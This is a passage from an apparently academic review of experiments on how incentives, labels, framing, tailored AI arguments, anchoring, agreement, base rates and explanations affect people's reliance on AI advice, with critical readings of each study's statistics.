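| Performance pay instead of fixed pay | +14.3 | +9.3 | +9.0 |
| Tournament instead of fixed pay | +4.5 | +5.7 | +7.0 |
| Mention of human experts, fixed pay | +8.9 | +3.9 | +5.2 |
| Mention of human experts, performance pay | −2.2 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Mention of human experts, tournament | +4.0 | +1.3 | +0.1 |

The effect of performance pay was about two to three times that of the direction of advice in Basel. Mentioning human experts had an effect similar in size to the Basel direction effect under fixed pay, but made almost no difference under performance pay. Perhaps people with money at stake had already decided to use the advice. But this difference between pay schemes was statistically significant only for the first listing, so it may not hold once people are used to the task.

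Relying more on the algorithm should have made people's estimates more accurate. When the researchers used both numbers to predict the true price, the best weighting gave the algorithm's recommendation about 16 times as much weight as the person's own initial estimate. People who gave the advice more weight did make smaller errors, but neither performance pay nor the mention of experts significantly reduced the errors of people who received advice.

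Greiner and colleagues suspect that large differences between people hid the benefit. When they recalculated the final estimates as if everyone in a group had given the advice that group's average weight, performance pay did reduce errors. But this benefit was small compared with the benefit of the advice itself. On the last five listings, receiving the algorithm's advice reduced the average error about 19 times as much as tournament pay did, and performance pay made no visible difference.

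Performance pay also made people work harder on their own estimates. With advice available, they spent about 24 seconds longer on the first listing, but only about 4 seconds longer on each of the last five. Most of the extra time went into the initial estimate, which did not become more accurate, and they then relied on it less. By contrast, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues note in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an early summary of the study, that incentives in experiments from 1986 and 1990 seemed to make people put in unproductive effort instead of using an algorithm.

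The result also seems to conflict with the idea that people avoid algorithms when more is at stake, because people on performance pay relied on the algorithm more than people on fixed pay, even though they had more to lose from a bad estimate.

Mentioning experts had a clearer effect on what people did than on what they thought of the advice. Under fixed pay, it raised their rating of the algorithm's credibility by only about 0.3 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. In a follow-up survey, 1,516 people rated advice from an algorithm that drew on human expertise. The researchers told some of them how the two were combined, for example that the experts had adjusted the algorithm's prediction or that the algorithm had adjusted the experts'. Average credibility ratings ranged from 6.1 to 6.2 out of 10 across the groups. Many participants could not recall the description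 afterwards, including almost two-thirds of those who had read that the algorithm adjusted the experts' predictions. Few customers may therefore notice when a company explains how people and software share the work.

### Bankers and their AI

In a field experiment at a large German savings bank, customers also followed advice more closely when a human had a part in it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, first built a model that advised on investing in personal loans. They then showed its advice to bankers, who could change it and had the final say. Customers visiting a branch received money to invest, made initial decisions, and then saw one of three kinds of advice before deciding again:

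- the AI's advice, labelled as the AI's
- the advice that bankers had produced with the AI, labelled as joint work
- the same joint advice, labelled as the banker's alone

Customers' final decisions were closer to the joint advice than to the pure AI advice, especially for riskier loans. Yang and colleagues found that the bankers' changes had not lowered the average quality of the advice, and that customers were better off when they followed it more closely. This is one of the few cases in which people's reliance on advice both increased and improved.

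The difference cannot be attributed to the label alone, because the bankers had significantly changed the kind of advice customers received. Customers may have found the bankers' version easier to accept because of what it recommended. Only the second and third groups saw the same advice under different labels, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. Mentioning the AI therefore did not noticeably put customers off as long as a banker was also involved.

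Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment to find out why people preferred the joint advice. People seemed to feel more comfortable relying on it, but the researchers found no evidence that people expected it to be more accurate because a human and an AI had combined their strengths. Customers at this bank benefited because the advice was good, but if greater comfort explains the preference, a banker's name would also make people more likely to follow bad advice.

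The result matters for rules that require human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which says people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. A company that adds a human check to catch errors may also make its customers less inclined to question the advice. If so, the check has to catch enough errors to make up for those the customers miss as a result.

### AI as employee, tool or independent system

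Some labels suggest who is responsible for the work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 human-resources and finance managers 20 minutes to check up to five documents for errors. Managers in the same field received the same documents, but some read that the drafter was an AI tool, others that it was an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, and others that it was a human employee called Alex.

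Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to how well they found errors or how often they asked for another review. But 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked for organisations that already listed AI systems on their organisational or workflow charts. Among managers from such organisations, those who read about an AI employee differed from those who read about an AI tool in several ways:

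- Their accuracy score fell by about 7 points, from 44 out of 100. The score rewards managers for finding real errors and penalises them for flagging things that are not errors.
- The share who asked for another review rose by 22 points, from 50%. The researchers rewarded this choice only when the manager had missed most of the errors.
- They assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI.

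The label seems to have made this group's reliance worse, since they missed more errors in identical documents. Asking for another review would offset some of the harm if the second reviewer was careful.

*The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, an article on the human-resources news site HRD, presents careless checking as what happens whenever managers start to see an AI as a coworker. The March 2026 draft of the research supports this only for the subgroup. If the subgroup made up 23% of the final sample too, only about 60 of these managers read each version of the text. Their organisations also differed from other managers' organisations in size and industry, although Wiles and colleagues found that those differences did not produce the same pattern.

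The descriptions also differed in more than the label. In the finance version, managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. It makes sense to check a new system more carefully than one you have worked with for that long. The experiment would have been a cleaner test of the word "employee" if both descriptions had given the same length of time.

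Descriptions of what an AI can do may also have unexpected effects. In *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025) described to 592 people an AI system for electricity customers on tariffs with changing prices. They described the AI's ability to act independently in either positive or negative terms, and did the same for its ability to learn, without changing the facts.

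Praising the AI's independence made people rely on it less. They may have taken this praise to mean they would lose control over their electricity use, though this is a guess. Praising the AI's ability to learn made people trust it more, and the more they trusted it, the more they relied on it. These results don't show whether people's reliance became more appropriate.

General information about AI seems to matter less. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025), 280 Italians read either a history of AI, a technical account of its abilities or a recipe for tiramisu, then rated AI systems for medicine, insurance and personal relationships. Their willingness to follow the AI's recommendations averaged 4.25 out of 7 after the history, 4.51 after the technical account and 4.30 after the recipe, and neither account differed significantly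 from the recipe. What the system was used for mattered more, and people trusted AI least in personal relationships. Guidi and colleagues collected only ratings, so the texts might still affect what people do with actual advice.

People's ratings of advice can also change when their behaviour does not. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, cite an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label. The label changed neither how much they relied on the advice nor how accurate they were.

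### What people make of stated accuracy

Most people respond sensibly to accuracy figures when the comparison is simple. At Ostfalia, 84% of students chose the algorithm when they could see that its odds were ten points better. Bizer and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Watson, in which learning that an algorithm had performed reliably in the past reduced algorithm aversion, but learning how it made decisions did not. This suggests that a track record may do more than an explanation to persuade people to use a good system.

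People also infer accuracy from details that may have nothing to do with it. Bizer and colleagues summarise 2021 research in which people rated an AI's recommendations more favourably when the numbers had more decimal places. A recommended rent of $831.47 looks more carefully calculated than $830, but the extra digits are not informative if the system is typically wrong by $100. In a 2020 study, people judged algorithms' predictions to be more accurate when they came quickly, but human predictions to be more accurate when they came slowly.

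Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead people if it comes from different cases than the ones they face. The AI in Haduong and Smith's experiment judged 86% of reviews correctly in a standard test, but only about half of those the participants saw, because the researchers had deliberately included many of its mistakes. They withheld the 86% figure to avoid influencing participants. If they had shared it, participants would have had good reason to rely on the AI far more than they should have. The same problem can arise when a company tests a system on ordinary cases but staff consult it mainly about difficult ones.

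People also have to decide how to use an accuracy figure. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a person has no other information. Someone who always follows the advice will be right 70% of the time. Someone who follows it at random 70% of the time and rejects it 30% of the time will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), though this might seem a natural way to use the figure.

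### Style and tailored arguments

Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues report in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* that wording can affect what people ask an algorithm to do. Wording can also affect whether people follow an algorithm's advice. This matters more with chatbots, because they can adapt their style and arguments to each user.

Rahman and colleagues tested style and arguments separately. They had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI, and then rank them again. They chose stocks for which any order was defensible and removed the companies' names. Before each conversation, they assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's own ranking.

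For half of the participants, the AI adapted its style, such as its tone, the length of its replies and how much it hedged, to their personality. Separately, for half of the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their values and circumstances. It might stress stability to someone who cared about security, or growth to someone who wanted to build wealth. The evidence and the order of the conversation stayed the same.

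Only the tailored arguments clearly changed people's rankings. They raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59% and about doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38 times). Matching the AI's style to the person had no reliable effect, although with 120 people in each half, the study could easily have missed a small one.

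The people who received tailored arguments said the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as significantly more correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy than the others did. People whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved more, even though they judged its advice to be less correct. This is partly because they had more room to move.

Tailored arguments increased reliance on the AI without improving it. A good human adviser also relates a recommendation to the client's values, but chooses one that suits the client. Here the researchers had assigned the ranking in advance, and the AI would have produced equally personal reasons for a different one. Participants could not have known this, so it was not foolish of them to listen. Similarly, in Basel, counterfactual explanations moved people's estimates closer to a random rent when that rent was lower than their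 own estimate.

Earlier studies of tone, which Rahman and colleagues review, also found that people's opinion of an AI does not always match its effect on their decisions. In one study, an AI with a dominant manner persuaded people more, but they liked it less. Matching the AI's style to the user's personality improved people's opinion of it without making it more persuasive. In another study, an AI's personality affected how trustworthy and competent people thought it was, but not how much they gave to charity. A company that chooses a chatbot's tone by asking users which version they prefer will therefore learn little about which version influences their decisions most.

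## Anchoring, agreement and neglect of base rates

People often can't check an AI's advice directly, so they use shortcuts to judge it. They may start from the AI's number and stay close to it, trust the AI because it usually agrees with them, or assume that a warning from an accurate system is probably right. These shortcuts can affect reliance whatever the direction or wording of the advice. They are often sensible, but each fails in a particular situation.

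| Shortcut | What the person sees | What they infer | When the inference fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A number, before they have formed a view | The right answer is near it | The number is wrong or irrelevant |
| Judging by agreement | How often the AI gives the same answer as they do | How accurate the AI is | The AI shares their mistakes, or avoids them |
| Base-rate neglect | A positive result from an accurate system | The condition is probably present | The condition is rare |

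### Starting from the AI's number

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. One explanation is that people start from the number and adjust it only until they reach an answer that seems plausible. Suppose an apartment owner would find any rent from $900 to $1,050 plausible. The owner would adjust an AI recommendation of $830 upwards and stop near $900, but would adjust a recommendation of $1,170 downwards and stop near $1,050.

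People may also move towards a recommendation because they think the AI knows something they don't, which is not a bias. To detect anchoring, researchers need cases in which people have good reason to reject the advice.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, created such cases by reversing some of an AI's correct predictions. They showed 47 people the AI's predictions and had them predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds. They rejected about 10% of the other predictions at either time limit. Extra time therefore helped them reject advice they had reason to doubt without making them reject more of the other advice.

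A second experiment, with 479 people, included a group who worked without the AI. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its prediction, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time. People who had the same 25 seconds but also saw the AI's prediction were right 37.5% of the time. Over all cases, the groups were about equally accurate, because the AI helped people on those it got right.

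Anchoring may not explain all of this damage. The AI was right on only about 60% of the test cases, but the researchers had told participants it was 85% accurate, so anyone who believed that figure had good reason to follow its advice. The effect of time in the first experiment is better evidence of anchoring, because participants had heard the same accuracy figure however long they had to answer.

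Another group in the second experiment also saw a label showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high. They were right on 43.8% of the same difficult cases. Rastogi and colleagues call this label an explanation, but it gives no reasons for the prediction.

Explanations may increase anchoring. In a house-price task reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people who saw explanations from SHAP, a method that credits each input with part of the prediction, tended to give final prices closer to the AI's. A modified version of SHAP did not have this effect. Being closer to the AI's price doesn't by itself show that the explanations did harm.

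### Who answers first

Researchers need an initial estimate to measure how much people change their answer after seeing advice, but asking for one also changes the decision. An owner who has written down $1,000 has their own number to start from and may not want to abandon it.

*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which the AI's recommendation acts as an anchor only if the person sees it before making their own judgement. An experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists broadly supports this assumption.

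Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 radiologists check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start. The other eight made their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's assessment. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding and displayed a red flag if the score was 60% or more.

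A finding with a score of 61% is hardly more likely to be present than one with a score of 59%, so a sharp rise at 60% in how often radiologists report findings shows that the flag itself influences them. The table shows how often they reported findings on either side of that line.

| AI's confidence | Flag | Saw the AI first | Diagnosed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

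The rise was 28 points for radiologists who saw the AI's output first and 15 points for those who diagnosed first. The order mattered mainly for less serious findings. The two groups agreed with the AI's flags on critical findings about equally often, perhaps because the radiologists examined these findings more carefully themselves.

Diagnosing first did not clearly improve accuracy. The group who saw the AI's advice first was 91% accurate and the group who diagnosed first was 90% accurate, a difference too small for the experiment to confirm. The AI itself was 94% accurate. On the findings that experts usually agree about, people who saw the advice first did slightly better when it was right and slightly worse when it was wrong. Those who diagnosed first hardly used the advice, changing their diagnosis only about 5% of the time when it differed from the AI's.

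The Basel participants had also given their own estimates first, yet they moved about 70% of the way to the recommendation, so committing to an answer doesn't always make people resist advice. The radiologists had an average of about nine years' experience, while the Basel participants probably had little idea what a stranger's apartment was worth. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier experiments on order that also conflict. In one, answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice, and in another, the order had no detectable effect.

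In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The gap gave the experts time to forget their first answers, so the AI's number could act as an anchor, but the researchers could still compare the later estimates with the earlier ones.

The AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence grew when the experts had limited time. The researchers call the AI's influence a moderate anchoring effect, but note that it is generally rational to give good independent advice about half the weight. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, so its influence was probably largely justified.

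Experts replaced correct earlier estimates with wrong ones after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%, which is a clearer sign of harm. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. But experts' estimates of tumour cells vary from one occasion to the next, and everyone had the AI's help the second time, so the experiment can't show how many of these correct estimates would have changed without it.

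Seeing an answer first can also keep people from noticing how little they know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it. Higher stakes raised the rate with advice to only 7%. People who have to answer before seeing the advice may notice that they are guessing.

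### Judging an AI by how often it agrees

People who never learn the right answers may judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. Suppose a person answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an adviser answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, we would expect:

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 54 | 6 |
| Person wrong | 36 | 4 |

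The person and the adviser agree on 58 of the 100 questions, 54 that both get right and 4 that both get wrong. Someone who treats agreement as accuracy would conclude that the adviser is right 58% of the time, when it is actually right 90% of the time. When the two disagree, the adviser is right in 36 of 42 cases, or 86% of the time.

Agreement also barely distinguishes good advisers from poor ones. An adviser who was only 60% accurate would agree with this person on 52 questions out of 100. Over 20 questions, they would agree about 10 times instead of 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An adviser who made exactly the same mistakes as the person would agree every time and still be right only 60% of the time.

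A person who knew their own accuracy could correct for this:

adviser's accuracy = (rate of agreement − 0.40) / 0.20

Here, (0.58 − 0.40) / 0.20 gives the true 90%. But the correction needs a lot of data, because one extra agreement in 20 questions raises the result by 25 percentage points.

Agreement is more informative on questions the person nearly always gets right. Someone who is 95% accurate would agree with the 90% accurate adviser 86% of the time. It therefore makes sense to pay most attention to questions one feels sure about, if that confidence is justified.

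Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people do this. They had 301 people predict whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The first 20 questions were ones that most people had answered confidently in a pilot study. The AI gave the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these questions, depending on the group. It was 70% accurate in every group, but nobody learned this.

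All groups then received identical advice on ten questions that people found harder. Those who had seen the most agreement from the AI switched to its answers more than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation. They relied on it more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

This shortcut led people to rely less on the AI that could have corrected their mistakes. On six of the first 20 questions, most people were confident but wrong. The AI that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes, while the AI that agreed least got all six right.

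In a second experiment, with 466 people, the researchers revealed the AI's overall accuracy after the first 20 questions. After that, the accuracy figure significantly affected reliance, but agreement had no significant overall effect. A simple track record can therefore largely replace agreement as people's guide to how much to rely on the AI.

Agreement seems to matter less when people are unsure of their own answers. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. The AI agreed with each person on one, five or nine of ten hard cases, and the number made little difference to how much people later relied on it. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases and felt less confident about them, so they had little reason to treat agreement as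 a sign of accuracy. They had also read that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that events it rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

Agreement with the AI made people more confident in their own predictions, unless they were learning the outcomes. *What's the Difference?* (2026) also cites evidence that people become more certain after an AI agrees with their first judgement. This added certainty is reasonable if the AI reached its answer independently and is fairly accurate, but harmful if the person and the AI are wrong for the same reason.

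Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, call this problem "false confirmation". In an earlier analysis of what appears to be the same pathology experiment, they found that experts stayed closer to the AI's estimate when it matched their own earlier mistake. Part of this link is unavoidable, because an expert who wrongly estimates 40% both times will match an AI estimate of 40% even if they ignore it. The experts also became more confident when the AI agreed with them, which is better evidence that its agreement influenced them.

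The researchers cite a study of ear infections in which almost no doctors changed a wrong diagnosis after an AI confirmed it. These cases made up two-thirds of all errors. A rule that people must review an AI's advice only when they disagree with it would miss all of them.

None of the experiments that varied agreement also tested explanations. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* cites the closest evidence, a study of clinicians deciding whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. The clinicians used explanations to justify their first decisions, but kept those decisions when the explanations contradicted them. People may therefore judge explanations by whether they agree with them, as they do advice.

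### Accurate systems and rare conditions

A positive result from an accurate system can still be wrong most of the time. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of women without cancer. For 1,000 women, the results would be:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
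| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The test is right for 899 women, or about 90%. But only 8 of the 107 women with a positive result have cancer, which is about 7%. There are so many healthy women that the 10% of them who get a false alarm far outnumber the women with cancer. If 30% of the women had cancer, 77% of the same test's positive results would be right.

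Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to the base rate, the share of people who have a condition. Even doctors often mistake the 80% detection rate for the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a program that cleared every woman would be 99% accurate but find no cancers.

The AI in *Who Goes First?* was 94% accurate, but only 52% of its flags were correct, because just 7% of the possible findings were present. A radiologist who knew only the 94% figure would trust the flags far too much.

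#### An AI that overdiagnoses a rare disease

An AI can make this problem worse if its training data are unrepresentative, as when they contain far more examples of one outcome than of others (class imbalance). An AI trained during a dengue outbreak, for example, may later diagnose dengue in people who have a cold.

Von Felten and colleagues tested how this affects reliance by having 46 people in the United Kingdom diagnose imaginary patients with a cold, influenza or dengue from ten symptoms. Participants read that colds were the most common human disease, influenza was common, and dengue was very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

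Each person judged 60 patients with advice from a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and 60 with advice from a model whose training data were about 90% dengue. On a standard test, the balanced model was 82% accurate and the unbalanced one 73%. The researchers then chose patients so that each model was right exactly half the time, so any difference in reliance would come from the kinds of mistakes the models made, not the number.

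| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer (relative AI reliance) | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first answer after wrong advice (relative self-reliance) | 58% | 75% |

Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people noticed the unbalanced model's systematic errors and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. People were also worse at telling its good advice from its bad. They gave up a right answer after wrong advice 25% of the time, about twice as often as they switched to right advice. With the balanced model, they switched to right advice more often than they gave up right answers.

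The unbalanced model also changed which diseases people diagnosed. By the published odds ratios, its advice raised the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold by about 58%, while the balanced model's advice lowered them by 21%. As people worked through more patients with the unbalanced model, they also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice, which suggests they had started to learn its bias.

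It's less clear that base-rate neglect was the cause. Before receiving any advice, people chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The researchers treat this as a sign that people took dengue's rarity into account, but that is still far too often for a disease with six local cases. However, the imaginary patients came from a dataset with equal numbers of cases of each disease, so dengue was much more common in the experiment than participants had been told.

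The experiment could therefore penalise people for using the base rate. Rejecting a dengue diagnosis because the disease was so rare would be sensible, but the researchers would count it as under-reliance if the imaginary patient had dengue. They also acknowledge that anchoring could explain some of the results. Repeating the experiment with patients who matched the stated base rates would help to separate the two.

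The researchers suggest that class imbalance may affect reliance more than explanations do, but they did not test explanations. They based the suggestion on a comparison with an earlier experiment on a different task. A feature-importance explanation might make base-rate neglect worse. If it lists fever and muscle pain as reasons for diagnosing dengue, it draws attention to the symptoms and leaves out how rare the disease is.

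Showing the base rate is a more direct remedy. Researchers have proposed giving counts of people instead of percentages, as in the screening table above. Another option is an icon array, a grid of symbols that shows people who have the condition in a different colour. Von Felten and colleagues cite evidence that icon arrays reduce base-rate neglect in medical decisions.

### What reviews of these biases have found

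Few experiments have examined how a specific bias affects people who use AI. According to von Felten and colleagues, much of the literature consists of reviews that apply ideas from psychology to AI and suggest solutions. They count a 2022 systematic review by Astrid Bertrand and colleagues, on decisions assisted by explanations, among these reviews.

A 2025 review by Nattapat Boonprakong and colleagues also criticised researchers for being vague about which bias they were studying, since different biases can produce the same behaviour. An expert who accepts a wrong AI estimate may have anchored on it, taken its agreement with their own view as confirmation or simply assumed that the machine was right. More time to decide might help with anchoring, but it wouldn't supply a missing base rate, such as how rare a disease is.

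The evidence that wrong advice does harm is stronger than the evidence on how to prevent it. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made wrong decisions 26% more likely. In Raees and Papangelis's review, seven experiments reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported a negative effect and six found no explicit effect. Not all the interventions were explanations, and the experiments measured appropriate reliance in different ways, so we can't tell from these counts which kinds of intervention work best.

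## What explanations do to reliance

People who can see an AI's reasons should not have to judge it by shortcuts, such as how often it agrees with them. But an explanation can become a shortcut too. Explanations can change reliance in at least four ways:

| What the explanation does | Effect when the advice is right | Effect when the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information for checking the advice | People follow it more | People follow it less |
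| Makes checking quicker or easier | People follow it more | People follow it less |
| Makes the AI look competent | People follow it more | People follow it more |
| Makes the AI seem responsible for the outcome | People follow it more | People follow it more |

To find out whether an explanation helps people check advice or merely persuades them, researchers need to include wrong advice and see how people respond to it. The apartment experiment could not test this because its recommended rents were random.

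### Making advice easier to check

By the early 2020s, several experiments had found that explanations left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suggested that this was because the explanations took too much work to check. If an AI answers a question about a passage of text and explains its answer in a paragraph, reading the paragraph carefully takes about as much effort as answering the question. People may then reasonably decide not to check the explanation.

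They tested this idea in five maze studies with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For some participants, a highlighted line showed the AI's route to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In the first study, 340 people solved small, medium or large mazes. The highlighted line reduced over-reliance only in the large mazes, where it saved the most work. It also made people more accurate there.

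Another 170 people received the AI's route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which took much more effort to follow. In the medium and large mazes, they followed wrong advice more often than people who saw the line, and about as often as people who saw no explanation. This is good evidence that ease of checking matters, because the line and the list contained the same information. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed wrong advice.

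People also checked more carefully when they had more to gain. The 114 participants in one study followed wrong advice less often when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Haduong and Smith's penalty for wrong answers about hotel reviews had no such benefit, perhaps because people who take extra time will eventually find a wall in a maze but may still miss a fake review.

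Few real explanations are as easy to check as a route through a maze, where a line through a wall proves the AI wrong. A list of the inputs that mattered most to a rent estimate can't prove the estimate right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues also designed their explanations to expose every mistake the AI made.

### Helping people choose, or just persuading them

Hotel reviews are a harder test, because highlighted words give only a hint about whether a review is fake. Schemmer and colleagues compared the 100 people who received unexplained advice with 99 who also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the AI's answer. The AI was right on half of the reviews in both groups.

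| | No explanation | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 30% | 39% |
| Kept a right first answer after wrong advice | 72% | 69% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The researchers concluded that the highlights reduced under-reliance, and that people had not simply followed the AI more often. They argued that if people had done so, they would also have kept significantly fewer right answers after wrong advice.

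The experiment was too small to support that argument. The share of right answers that people kept fell by 2.4 points, but the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 10-point fall to a 5-point rise. Explanations increased switching to right advice by about 7 points more than they increased switching to wrong advice. Judging from the published t-values, that difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so the results are also compatible with explanations persuading people equally whether the advice was right or wrong.

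The accuracy results are also inconclusive. Advice raised accuracy by 2.5 points in the group with highlights and lowered it by 1.6 points in the other group, a statistically significant difference. But about 40% of that difference arose because the group with highlights happened to start with lower accuracy, and the groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

#### Highlights with no meaning

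In an earlier hotel-review experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, one group saw the AI's answer with words highlighted at random. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that real highlights raised accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13) and random highlights by 7 points (3 to 10).

Random highlights contain no information about the AI's reasons, so they probably helped by making people follow the AI more often. This improved accuracy because the AI was much better at the task than the participants. Following the AI more often would not have helped if it had been right only half the time, like the one in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. Most of the benefit of the real highlights may also have come from getting people to follow the AI more often, since the three-point difference between real and random highlights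 could be due to chance.

#### Examples that mislead

Some systems explain an answer by showing similar cases from their training data. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested this with 274 people who identified bird species in 12 photographs. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. The AI was right on seven of the 12.

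One group saw no explanation. A second saw which parts of the photograph most influenced the AI's advice, a third saw the two training photographs that the AI treated as most similar, and a fourth saw those two photographs with their important parts marked.

| | No explanation | Important parts | Similar examples | Examples with parts marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 41% | 33% | 49% | 50% |
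| Gave up a right first answer after wrong advice | 11% | 16% | 21% | 27% |
| Final accuracy | 67% | 66% | 65% | 63% |

Combined, the two groups that saw examples gave up correct answers about 13 percentage points more often than people who saw no explanation (95% confidence interval 1 to 25). They also seemed to switch to correct advice more often, a pattern we would expect from persuasion. The analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures need replication before anyone relies on them.

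A likely reason is that the examples looked convincing even when the AI was wrong. An AI that mistakes one species of sparrow for another will probably choose training photographs that look much like the bird being identified. A person who compares them sees a good match and takes it as confirmation that the AI is right.

In the second part of the experiment, participants saw only an explanation and had to guess what the AI would answer. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was good, people who saw examples were about 34 points more accurate at guessing its answer than people who saw only the important parts. So the examples helped people predict the AI's wrong answers without helping them recognise that those answers were wrong. Designers who test an explanation by asking whether people can predict the system's output could therefore choose one that makes reliance worse.

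### Looking competent and taking responsibility

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how explanations persuade people. With an AI's help, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The original model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it wrong half the time.

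After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how these ratings related to the number of times a person gave up a right answer for wrong advice. In what appear to be standard deviations, the result for perceived transparency was:

total (0.17) = direct (−0.26) + through trust in the AI's competence (0.21) + through the AI's responsibility (0.22)

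Overall, people who found the AI more transparent abandoned more of their own correct answers. But among people who thought the AI equally competent and responsible, those who found it more transparent abandoned fewer. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people resist wrong advice, but also makes them trust the AI's competence and hand it responsibility, and that these two effects together outweigh the benefit.

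The explanation itself had much less effect than it appears from these numbers. Only the explanation was randomly assigned, and the published correlations imply that people who saw it adopted wrong advice about 0.3 more times over the 12 cars. That difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). The explanation did make people rate the AI as more transparent, but it was only weakly related to trust and responsibility.

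Participants also gave their ratings after the task, so someone who had adopted many of the AI's answers might then have decided that it must be competent, or that it was to blame for any mistakes. Because people who found the AI transparent also tended to trust its competence (a correlation of 0.77), the effects of transparency and trust are hard to separate. The direct benefit of transparency appeared only after the researchers adjusted for trust and responsibility. Without any adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent adopted slightly more wrong advice.

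Neither trust nor responsibility significantly predicted how often people adopted right advice, though explanations should increase this too if they persuade people. Matschak and colleagues suggest that admitting a mistake takes more effort than deferring to an AI when one is unsure. The result may also reflect their decision to count switches rather than measure the share of opportunities people took, since someone whose first answers are mostly right has few opportunities to switch from a wrong answer to a right one.

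A better test would vary responsibility directly, for example by telling a random half of the participants that they would have to justify their decisions. If responsibility matters as much as the model implies, those participants should reject wrong advice more often, and explanations should do them less harm.

#### More explanation does not always mean more reliance

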